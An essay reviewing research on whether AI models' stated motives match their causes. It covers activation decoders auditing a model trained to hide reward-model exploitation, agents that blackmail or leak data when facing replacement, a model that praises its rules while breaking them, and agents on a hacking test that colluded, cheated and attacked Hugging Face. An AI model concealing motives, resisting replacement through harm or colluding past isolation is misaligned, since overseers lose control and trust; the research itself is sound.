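Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs can expose a motive that a model conceals. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide this.

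An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model and examined it with various tools. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for examining activations.

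That is a large improvement, though the agents still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of attempts. NLAs didn't significantly raise the number of odd habits the agents found. Text from an NLA trained on a later layer named particular biases but never mentioned reward models. The motive was also unusually easy to put into words, because the invented documents had described it at length and the verbaliser began as a copy of the model trained on them. A motive that nobody has written about might be much harder to decode.

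### Editing the decoded text

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by changing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the decoded text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description so that it mentioned a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations:

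h → h + α‖h‖ × (AR(z′) − AR(z)) / ‖AR(z′) − AR(z)‖

Here z′ is the edited description and α sets the strength of the edit. The intervention worked about half the time. "Rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were garbled.

Another experiment comes closer to testing a motive. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the text decoded from the model's activations, and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random alteration had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by putting the word "odd" into the activations. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't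 reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the decoded text captured a belief the model held before it chose. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading. The edit carries the information that even numbers bring a penalty, and the model may simply respond as it would if that information were in its instructions. This would show that the altered state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular answer.

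Eftekharizadeh's results suggest also comparing an edit's effect with that of an equally strong edit to an irrelevant detail. In Llama-3.2-3B, an effect that was larger than a random edit's was mostly no larger than a scrambled edit's. *VERS* (2026) edits decoded text to change whether a model doubts its own reasoning, and it uses only weak edits because stronger control edits also suppressed doubt. If decoded text from the condo choice called A "cheap", changing that to "expensive" should push the model towards B much more than an equally strong edit that changes "brick" to "stone".

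### False sentences in good reconstructions

Decoded text contains many false claims. For the rabbit couplet, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. The essay *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of its claims about details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for recurring themes. Unlike these claims about a text, claims about the model's reasons can't be checked by rereading the conversation.

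Good reconstruction doesn't fill this gap. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the words alone. If so, the claim about the model's decision could be false or missing without making the reconstruction less accurate.

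Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general point, which the condos can illustrate. Take an NLA that correctly writes "price" when an activation concerns price. Build a second one that swaps the words "price" and "light" in every description, and swaps them back just before reconstruction. Writing s for the swap, the second reconstruction is

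AR(s(s(z))) = AR(z)

so both NLAs get exactly the same score. Yet the buyer would read "price" in one description and "light" in the other. No reconstruction score, however high, can show that the words mean what she takes them to mean. In practice, training on English summaries makes such a code unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only a little, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly relies on their ordinary meaning.

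An NLA's explanations can make ordinary sense and still be false, as the essay on robustness shows. It describes two NLAs trained for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting with Claude's usual summaries and the other with summaries that Claude was told to make false. After the main training, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent, but only 7.6 per cent of the first's claims about the text were accurate, and 0.7 per cent of the second's. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been most of what the reconstructor needed.

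Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, slowed the growth of false claims by having the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that fit a description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by having another language model reward accurate ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The scoring model cannot check claims about a model's inner state, so their scoring rules neither reward nor penalise such claims, and this training does not directly make a decoded motive more accurate.

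### Whether decoded text names the cause

One of Denamganaï's experiments resembles the condo case. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint pointing to one option. In half the cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in the other half it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of conversation look alike, so telling them apart requires running the model without the hint.

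A simple classifier trained on the activations could often detect whether the hint had made the difference. On one set of questions it scored 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But none of the decoded descriptions, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. Both models are small, and because Denamganaï decoded only one position in each conversation, text decoded from other positions might have mentioned a hint.

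Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Early in training, descriptions became better at revealing the hint's influence, but neither longer training nor a better NLA improved them further. One explanation they consider is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against this, at least for his models and hints.

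They also found that decoded text can reveal what a model is doing even when the model hides it. When a broken tool made a clerical task impossible and Qwen3-8B invented a record, the decoded text contained phrases such as "mock license records". These phrases describe the act but don't explain why the model did it.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same difficulty in real conversations. None of the three activation-reading tools they tried helped another model predict which edits to a prompt would change behaviour any better than it could from the transcript alone. NLA text usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But where changing the feature did change the behaviour, the text explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims. In the condo example, such text would mention a low price and a choice of A, and the buyer would have to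 connect them.

### Human words for unfamiliar states

Some critics object that an NLA may describe an unfamiliar computation in human terms such as "fear" or "wanting power" because those are the words available to it. The concern has some basis, since the verbaliser first learns to write from another language model's guesses about what a model is thinking.

The essay on robustness offers evidence that training can remove an imposed motive. Experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's summaries. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, then stopped entirely within the first 12 per cent of the main training. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, mentions fell to 0.6 per cent of descriptions within 200 rounds of training.

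A fixed remark about Carthage doesn't help distinguish one activation from another. But the phrase "fear of shutdown" would help if it appeared whenever a conversation concerned shutdown, even if nothing like fear was involved, so there would be no reason for training to remove it.

The original paper's strongest evidence concerns a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When Opus 4.6 was tested for destructive actions while coding, the decoded text suggested this suspicion in 16 per cent of cases, though the model never expressed it. In real conversations, the rate was below 1 per cent. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and pushing the activations towards or away from awareness of testing raised or lowered it accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that a state representing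 artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way as a belief about being tested.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The decoded text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, which is a better reading than taking the word "deception" as evidence that it had planned to deceive.

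The paper's evidence supports words for what a model represents, such as "Russian" or "rewarded", better than words for how it feels or what it wants. A word like "fear" would be justified if it predicted more than a neutral description does. For example, a model that fears shutdown should try to avoid it by quite different means in different situations, but a model can represent the topic of shutdown without doing so.

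### Putting questions to activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its developers train it on questions whose answers they already know. *Activation Oracles* (2025) illustrates the method with a model fine-tuned to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle given that model's activations named the secret word and the aim of the game.

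The condo buyer could ask an oracle directly whether the price mattered, while an NLA's text might never mention it. But the oracle's answer could come from the question itself, because price matters to people choosing homes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. An NLA's text is better evidence in this respect because no question prompts it. It can also point to possibilities that nobody would have thought to ask about, such as a model treating an English speaker as Russian.

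*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vague answers among the problems with current oracles. It adds that an oracle may just recover the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. An oracle that recovered the two listings could give the buyer a sensible account of the choice without finding anything about how the model made it. In Denamganaï's hint experiment, an oracle did no better than the NLA, though he prompted it only with "Describe this text" and never asked about the hint.

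### A second speaker

Decoding a model's activity into text mostly moves the problem of plausible but possibly false motives to a second model. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it can give a conventional account of a choice, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1. Plunkett and colleagues could train models on correct reports because they had chosen the weights themselves, but for a motive that nobody planted, there is no known correct report to compare with.

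A system trained to describe a model's activations in words has some advantages over the model's own account. Activations can hold information that the model leaves out of its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the system may describe the activations honestly even when the model itself would deceive, because its training rewards only descriptions from which they can be reconstructed. The descriptions could still be mistaken, but researchers can turn them into edits to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

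If the decoded text from the condo choice mentioned a bargain, the buyer would have good reason to raise A's price and ask again. She should still try changing the price if the text mentioned only sunlight.

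## What changes when humans tell models their reasons

Developers tell a model why they want it to behave in a certain way. They do this partly because the usual alternative, training it on examples of good behaviour, often doesn't make clear what the examples are for.

Suppose an estate agency fine-tunes a model on a thousand examples, each recommending one of two condos. The recommended condo is always cheaper and closer to a school. The agency wants the model to save buyers money, but a model that had learned to favour condos near schools would reproduce all thousand examples just as well. The agency would notice the mistake only when the cheaper condo was further from a school, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

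Bayes' theorem shows what a stated reason can add. Let m₁ be the motive of saving money, m₂ the motive of living near a school, D the examples and r the reason the agency gives. If the examples depend only on the motive behind them, then

P(m₁ | D, r) / P(m₂ | D, r) = [P(m₁ | r) / P(m₂ | r)] × [P(D | m₁) / P(D | m₂)]

Both motives predict the same recommendations, so the last fraction equals 1. A learner's choice between them then depends entirely on what it believes apart from the examples, and a stated reason such as "we recommend these homes because they cost less" can change those beliefs. The formula describes an ideal learner, and a neural network may not behave like one.

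### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this with cheese. They started from Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and wrote two model specifications for it. Both contained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained them by affordability, a liking for things that are cheap and easy to get, and the other by a liking for things associated with American culture. The experiment had three steps:

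1. Train one copy of the model on many artificial documents discussing the affordability specification, and another copy on documents discussing the American one. Li and colleagues call this stage model spec midtraining, because it comes between the initial training on text and the fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tune both copies on an identical set of chats that express the cheese preferences.
3. Ask both copies about subjects unrelated to cheese.

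The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The American copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have caused the difference. Copies trained only on the documents showed the values less strongly, so the cheese chats also had an effect.

How much they contributed is less certain. Documents praising American culture could make a model more pro-American without any help from cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by repeating the experiment on six models. With T as the strength of a value in a model's answers, they calculated

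[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also saw the cheese chats, and the second is their effect on a model that did not. If the documents' effect did not depend on the chats, the two would be equal and the result would be zero.

| Model | Affordability | American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
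| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve results are clearly above zero. A seventh, Gemma's for American values, is barely above zero, and the other five could be due to chance. Llama showed the largest effect for American values and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their replication is approximate. It still suggests that a stated reason doesn't reliably change what a small model learns from ambiguous examples, and that the documents alone can produce much of the change.

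### Agents that learn of their replacement

Li and colleagues also tried a more serious task. A model working as a company's email agent discovers from its messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. For this test, they wrote a specification explaining how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't let ends justify means. The specification also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that didn't resemble the email task.

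The comparison method used fine-tuning conversations with a chain of thought but no documents. It follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for teaching models to reason about safety rules.

| Harmful behaviour (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68 | 54 |
| Comparison method | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

When Baines and colleagues re-tested the published models, they measured 3 and 11 per cent in the last row, so the main result holds. The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5 and a modest one for Qwen3, where the comparison method's rate also approached zero once it had enough examples. The documents' clearest advantage was that they gave similar results with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples.

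Explaining the specification in documents first helped more than only demonstrating the reasoning in conversations. The comparison conversations contained reasoning that followed the specification, so this test didn't compare giving reasons with giving none.

### Rules with reasons and rules with subrules

Another experiment by Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reasons. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and what they required. The second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead split each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. The models trained on the same amount of text in all three cases.

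Both the reasons and the subrules reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. Li and colleagues also counted what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act:

| Policy misuse (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the estate agency's rule is "never recommend a home the buyer can't afford". A model might argue that a condo priced just within the buyer's budget complies, even if she couldn't afford the service charge. A subrule about service charges would prevent this. The reason for the rule, that buyers who overspend may lose their homes, would also cover a case nobody at the agency had thought of, such as a mortgage whose interest rate is about to jump. But the model has to work out more from a reason, and a subrule is more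 dependable in the case it was written for, so it isn't surprising that both helped.

### Examples that include their reasons

In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the reasons were in documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put them in the training examples. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, which chose the harmful option in 22 per cent of tests that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

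They then generated new responses while instructing the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI and to work openly within society's rules, and removed this instruction before training. The assistant still declined the harmful option but was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The models had their hidden reasoning switched off, so the reasons were in the text addressed to users, and Claude was in effect learning from stated motives.

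These transcripts closely resembled the tests, so the model might have learned only how to behave in that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made conversations in which the user has the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice brought the rate down to about 1 per cent, which matched the result from about 85 million tokens of the earlier transcripts. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no training.

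Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The figures support this, but the responses being compared differ in more than their reasons. In the sample they print, the response with ethical reasoning also plans to object openly to an unfair test and to raise the problem through proper channels. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as its explanation. A cleaner experiment would take the best responses, delete only the sentences that give reasons, and train a second model on what remains.

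Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories that narrated AI characters' reasons. Together these reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. They don't know which features of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

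### Whether the text needs to contain the right reasons

Models may improve simply because they read more about good and bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported evidence for this. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, including why they rejected the alternative, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. The two differed as expected on questions close to the documents. In most chat tests, though, they scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a copy that had read neither set. In tests of agents, all three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the subject more salient, whether they described good or bad behaviour.

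This can't explain all of Li and colleagues' results. The two sets of cheese documents had different effects, and reasons prevented more policy misuse than subrules did in a specification of the same length. OpenAI's documents were also mostly fictional scenarios. Its models received no safety training afterwards, so if reasons work by clarifying what ambiguous examples are meant to teach, there were no examples for them to clarify.

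Rewarding good behaviour, like stating reasons, can improve how models act in new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the subjects covered in training.

### When examples contradict the reason

Baines and colleagues' main experiment shows how easily examples can override a stated reason. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Its Charter bases each assignment on the crews' qualifications and how recently they last worked, and never mentions cost. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.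 They then gave both copies 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit favoured the same crew.

In new cases where the Charter and profit conflicted, the Charter model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The stated reasons had determined which motive each model learned from the ambiguous examples, more decisively than in the cheese experiment. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive. This time the Charter model followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent.

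An ideal learner might also have come to conclude, as the Charter model did, that its trainers wanted profit. Suppose the documents had made the Charter a million times more likely than profit as the motive, and each contrary example was ten times more likely if the motive was profit. Six such examples would cancel the documents' effect (10⁶ is a million), and the model saw 164.

But in conversation, the Charter model endorsed the Charter about as often as before. A developer who relied on what it said would have missed the change in its behavior. Plunkett and colleagues' models learned both their preferences and how to describe them from the same choices. The Charter model learned what to say about its motives from the documents, and a few examples then changed what it did. When Baines and colleagues trained another model by reinforcement learning and let it reason before choosing, it sometimes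 quoted the Charter word for word in its chain of thought and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The documents gave some protection in the test with the email agent. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a version not given the documents. With 20 per cent contrary examples, the rate was 67 per cent, the same as the original model's.

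Reasons and descriptions also had a weak effect on how well models followed rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In one version of the Charter experiment, the examples covered only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time after reading about them, compared with 19 per cent without the documents. Gemma 3 27B followed them 37 per cent of the time with the documents and 26 per cent without. These gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them. The task is artificial, and Baines and colleagues mostly trained each version once, but the results should worry a developer who hopes to explain a rule instead of demonstrating it.

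### The reasons in developers' specifications

Developers around the world now publish model specifications, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them. Anthropic and OpenAI both give reasons in theirs, for somewhat different purposes.

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of principles. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company changed its approach because it came to believe that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations. The current text, *Claude's Constitution*, mostly sets out considerations for Claude to weigh. It gives reasons even for the few things Claude should never do, since Anthropic wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree". Anthropic wrote the document with Claude as its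 main audience.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) began with an overview of goals and trade-offs, mainly for human readers. The rest gave the model direct instructions, with commentary in separate blocks. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a reason much like Anthropic's, that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also explains existing principles more clearly.

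The two companies still differ over what the model should do with the reasons. Anthropic hopes that Claude will adopt them. OpenAI mainly wants its model to use them to work out what people want. It also warns the model, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that privately deciding what someone "really" wants would undermine that person's agency. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October update, if anything, widened the difference.

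Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle which approach is better, because reasons and subrules both helped, and real specifications mix the two. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec and is testing new ways to teach them its values.

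### Whether a model shares the reason

ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* asks what it would mean for Claude to understand and agree with Anthropic's limits, and calls for signs of Claude debating them. Such debate might be weak evidence of understanding or agreement, since the Charter model could discuss and endorse a motive it had mostly stopped acting on.

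It is easier to test whether a reason steers a model's choices. Baines and colleagues did so by raising the price of the crew that the Charter favoured. As the price rose, the model that had seen only ambiguous examples followed the Charter at a steady rate, while the model that had seen 2 per cent contrary examples followed it less and less. The Charter therefore steered the first model's choices even when the favoured crew was more expensive, which makes it a motive in the minimal sense. This doesn't show that the model understood why such a charter might be worth having. The weak results for the two clauses without examples are evidence that it didn't, because someone who understood and accepted the Charter would apply all seven clauses.

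A model could also understand a reason and only act as if it shared that reason. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Model Spec Midtraining* worried that a model that already knew it was an AI might recognise the training documents as a description of how its developers wanted it to act, and "play along". The reply was that the method is normally used before a model has learned to be an assistant, and that realistic, varied documents should help. But the test with the email agent used models that were already assistants, so the worry applies to that test.

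Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take it as a sign that the models don't fully identify with the character that the constitution describes.

### Whether developers give their real reasons

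A specification also states a company's motives, and that statement may be as incomplete as anyone else's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a core reason for the document is the belief that many people, not a few, should benefit from AI and control it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, summarises Anthropic's opening argument as the claim that powerful AI is coming and is dangerous, so it is important that Anthropic builds it first and in the right way. Both companies also sell their models, and predictable behaviour attracts customers. Like the finance minister with her sugar tax, a company can give a good justification that isn't its main motive.

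The omission may affect the model less than the public. The cheese models generalised from the reason in their documents, whatever Li and colleagues themselves thought of American culture. This gives developers a practical incentive to state the reason they want a model to act on. Suppose the estate agency favours condos near schools because their sellers pay a higher commission, but tells its model that families need schools. When sellers elsewhere start paying more, the model will keep recommending condos near schools.

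The public wants to know what the company will do when following its stated reason would reduce its income. Publishing the reason may bind the company somewhat, because customers and journalists can hold it to what it said. They would learn more from what the company decides in those cases, such as whether it lets its model recommend a cheaper condo that pays no commission.

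## What goes wrong when people take stated motives as causes

Suppose the condo buyer believes the model when it writes that it chose A for the natural light. Her mistake might develop like this:

1. She takes the sentence to mean that light made the difference, so the model would have picked B if A had been dark.
2. She acts on that belief. She works nights and sleeps during the day, so she tells the model that light doesn't matter to her and asks again.
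3. The model still picks A, because A is still cheaper. This time it writes that it chose A for the quiet bedroom.
4. She concludes that A wins on two separate grounds and buys it. Neither explanation mentioned the price, so she never asks why A was so cheap, and she finds the leaking roof after moving in.

Her second question was a fair test of the first explanation. If the model had based its choice on light, it should have chosen B when told to ignore light. She didn't notice that it had kept its old choice, because the new explanation fitted that choice so well.

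An estate agency could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Say 30 of every 100 condos that its model recommends need major repairs, because the model favours cheap condos and run-down condos are cheap. The explanations keep mentioning light, so the agency instructs the model to give light less weight. The explanations then stop mentioning light, which looks like progress, but

P(needs repairs | do(light counts for less)) = P(needs repairs | do(no change)) = 0.30

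### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite three studies that measure a related mistake, in which people accept a wrong answer because the explanation is convincing.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They took 500 common-sense questions, picked the second-best answer to each, and told models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. People rated how convincing each answer was as 1, 3 or 5. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while two other models' explanations raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10, from about 3.7. The starting averages differed by more than any model's explanations raised them, presumably because different people did the rating.

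In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Compared with ratings from an earlier study without arguments, arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. They also lowered the ratings of right answers, by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when an obvious answer is called "plausible", people may take this to mean that it is at most plausible. The average gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 and 1.9 points to about 1.0 in both sets, though people still rated the right answers higher.

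In the third study, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted a model's answers to 40 questions, 30 of which it had answered wrongly. They also said what their trust was based on. About 65 per cent of the time they named the explanation, and in those cases wrong answers scored 4.53 and right answers 4.59. When they named their own knowledge, wrong answers scored 4.47 and right answers 5.76. People who spot an error will naturally credit their own knowledge, so the comparison partly separates people who spotted errors from those who didn't. The most trusted explanations tended to read like expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations, statistics or equations. Explanations that used flattery or sympathy were generally trusted less.

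In all three studies, the researchers chose the answer and had a model argue for it. Fan and colleagues also discarded the explanations that scored lowest for trustworthiness before showing any to participants. The studies show that language models can argue persuasively for wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence of how often a model's ordinary explanation of its own answer misleads people.

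### Feeling that one understands the model

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a study closer to ordinary use. They took the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

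Five groups of 25 people saw different material. One group saw only the answers, another saw R1's chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of it. The last two groups saw arguments written by another model, DeepSeek V3. One saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Responses that rated it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer (%) |
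|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 72.4 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The chain of thought led people to accept more right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was about 4 percentage points higher with the one-sided argument, but that is roughly four judgements in a group of this size and could easily be chance.

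The last column is better evidence of people taking a stated motive as a cause. People most often felt they understood how the AI had reached its answer after reading the one-sided argument, even though a different model wrote it after the answer was given. They felt this least often after reading the chain of thought, which R1 wrote before answering. Some may have been rating how clear the text was, but a reader who finds an explanation clear may well treat it as an account of how the AI reached its answer.

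That feeling also affected which answers people accepted. When they rated a chain of thought as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, but only 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct.

Hong and Roth tested whether explanations helped people predict the model's behaviour. The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Some participants noticed the explanations' limits. One explanation said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When the follow-up question changed the conditions, a participant wrote that they weren't sure the model would still give that answer.

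### When explanations improved people's judgement

In Palod and colleagues' study, only arguments for and against an answer both raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though the groups were small and the improvement may not be reliable. The benefit depended on what people already knew. Those who thought they might solve a problem given time judged 64.0 per cent of answers correctly with both arguments, compared with 47.4 per cent with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the solution did worse with both arguments, judging 61.5 per cent correctly compared with 80.0 per cent with the answer alone, although there were few of them.

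Palta and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their participants needed only common sense to answer the questions, and showing them both arguments narrowed the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers. An argument against a wrong answer can alert someone who doesn't know the subject, but someone who already knows the right answer has less to learn from an argument against it and may start to doubt it.

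*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions in trust evaluation, the task of judging how far one party can rely on another. Explanations that set out a language model's reasoning step by step raised their accuracy by 28.97 per cent and their confidence by a similar 24.73 per cent. These volunteers were judging the case itself, whereas Hong and Roth's participants had to predict what the model would do. A step-by-step account of the evidence can help people judge a case even if it leaves out what caused the model's answer. The benefit also depends on how often the explanations are right, and Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers in their study wrong.

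### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

Sometimes people need to know a model's motive after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

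The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each had to obtain a secret code by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be completed as intended. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many were looking for ways to cheat.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their evidence consisted of what the agents had written while acting and included no answers to investigators' questions about why they had acted.

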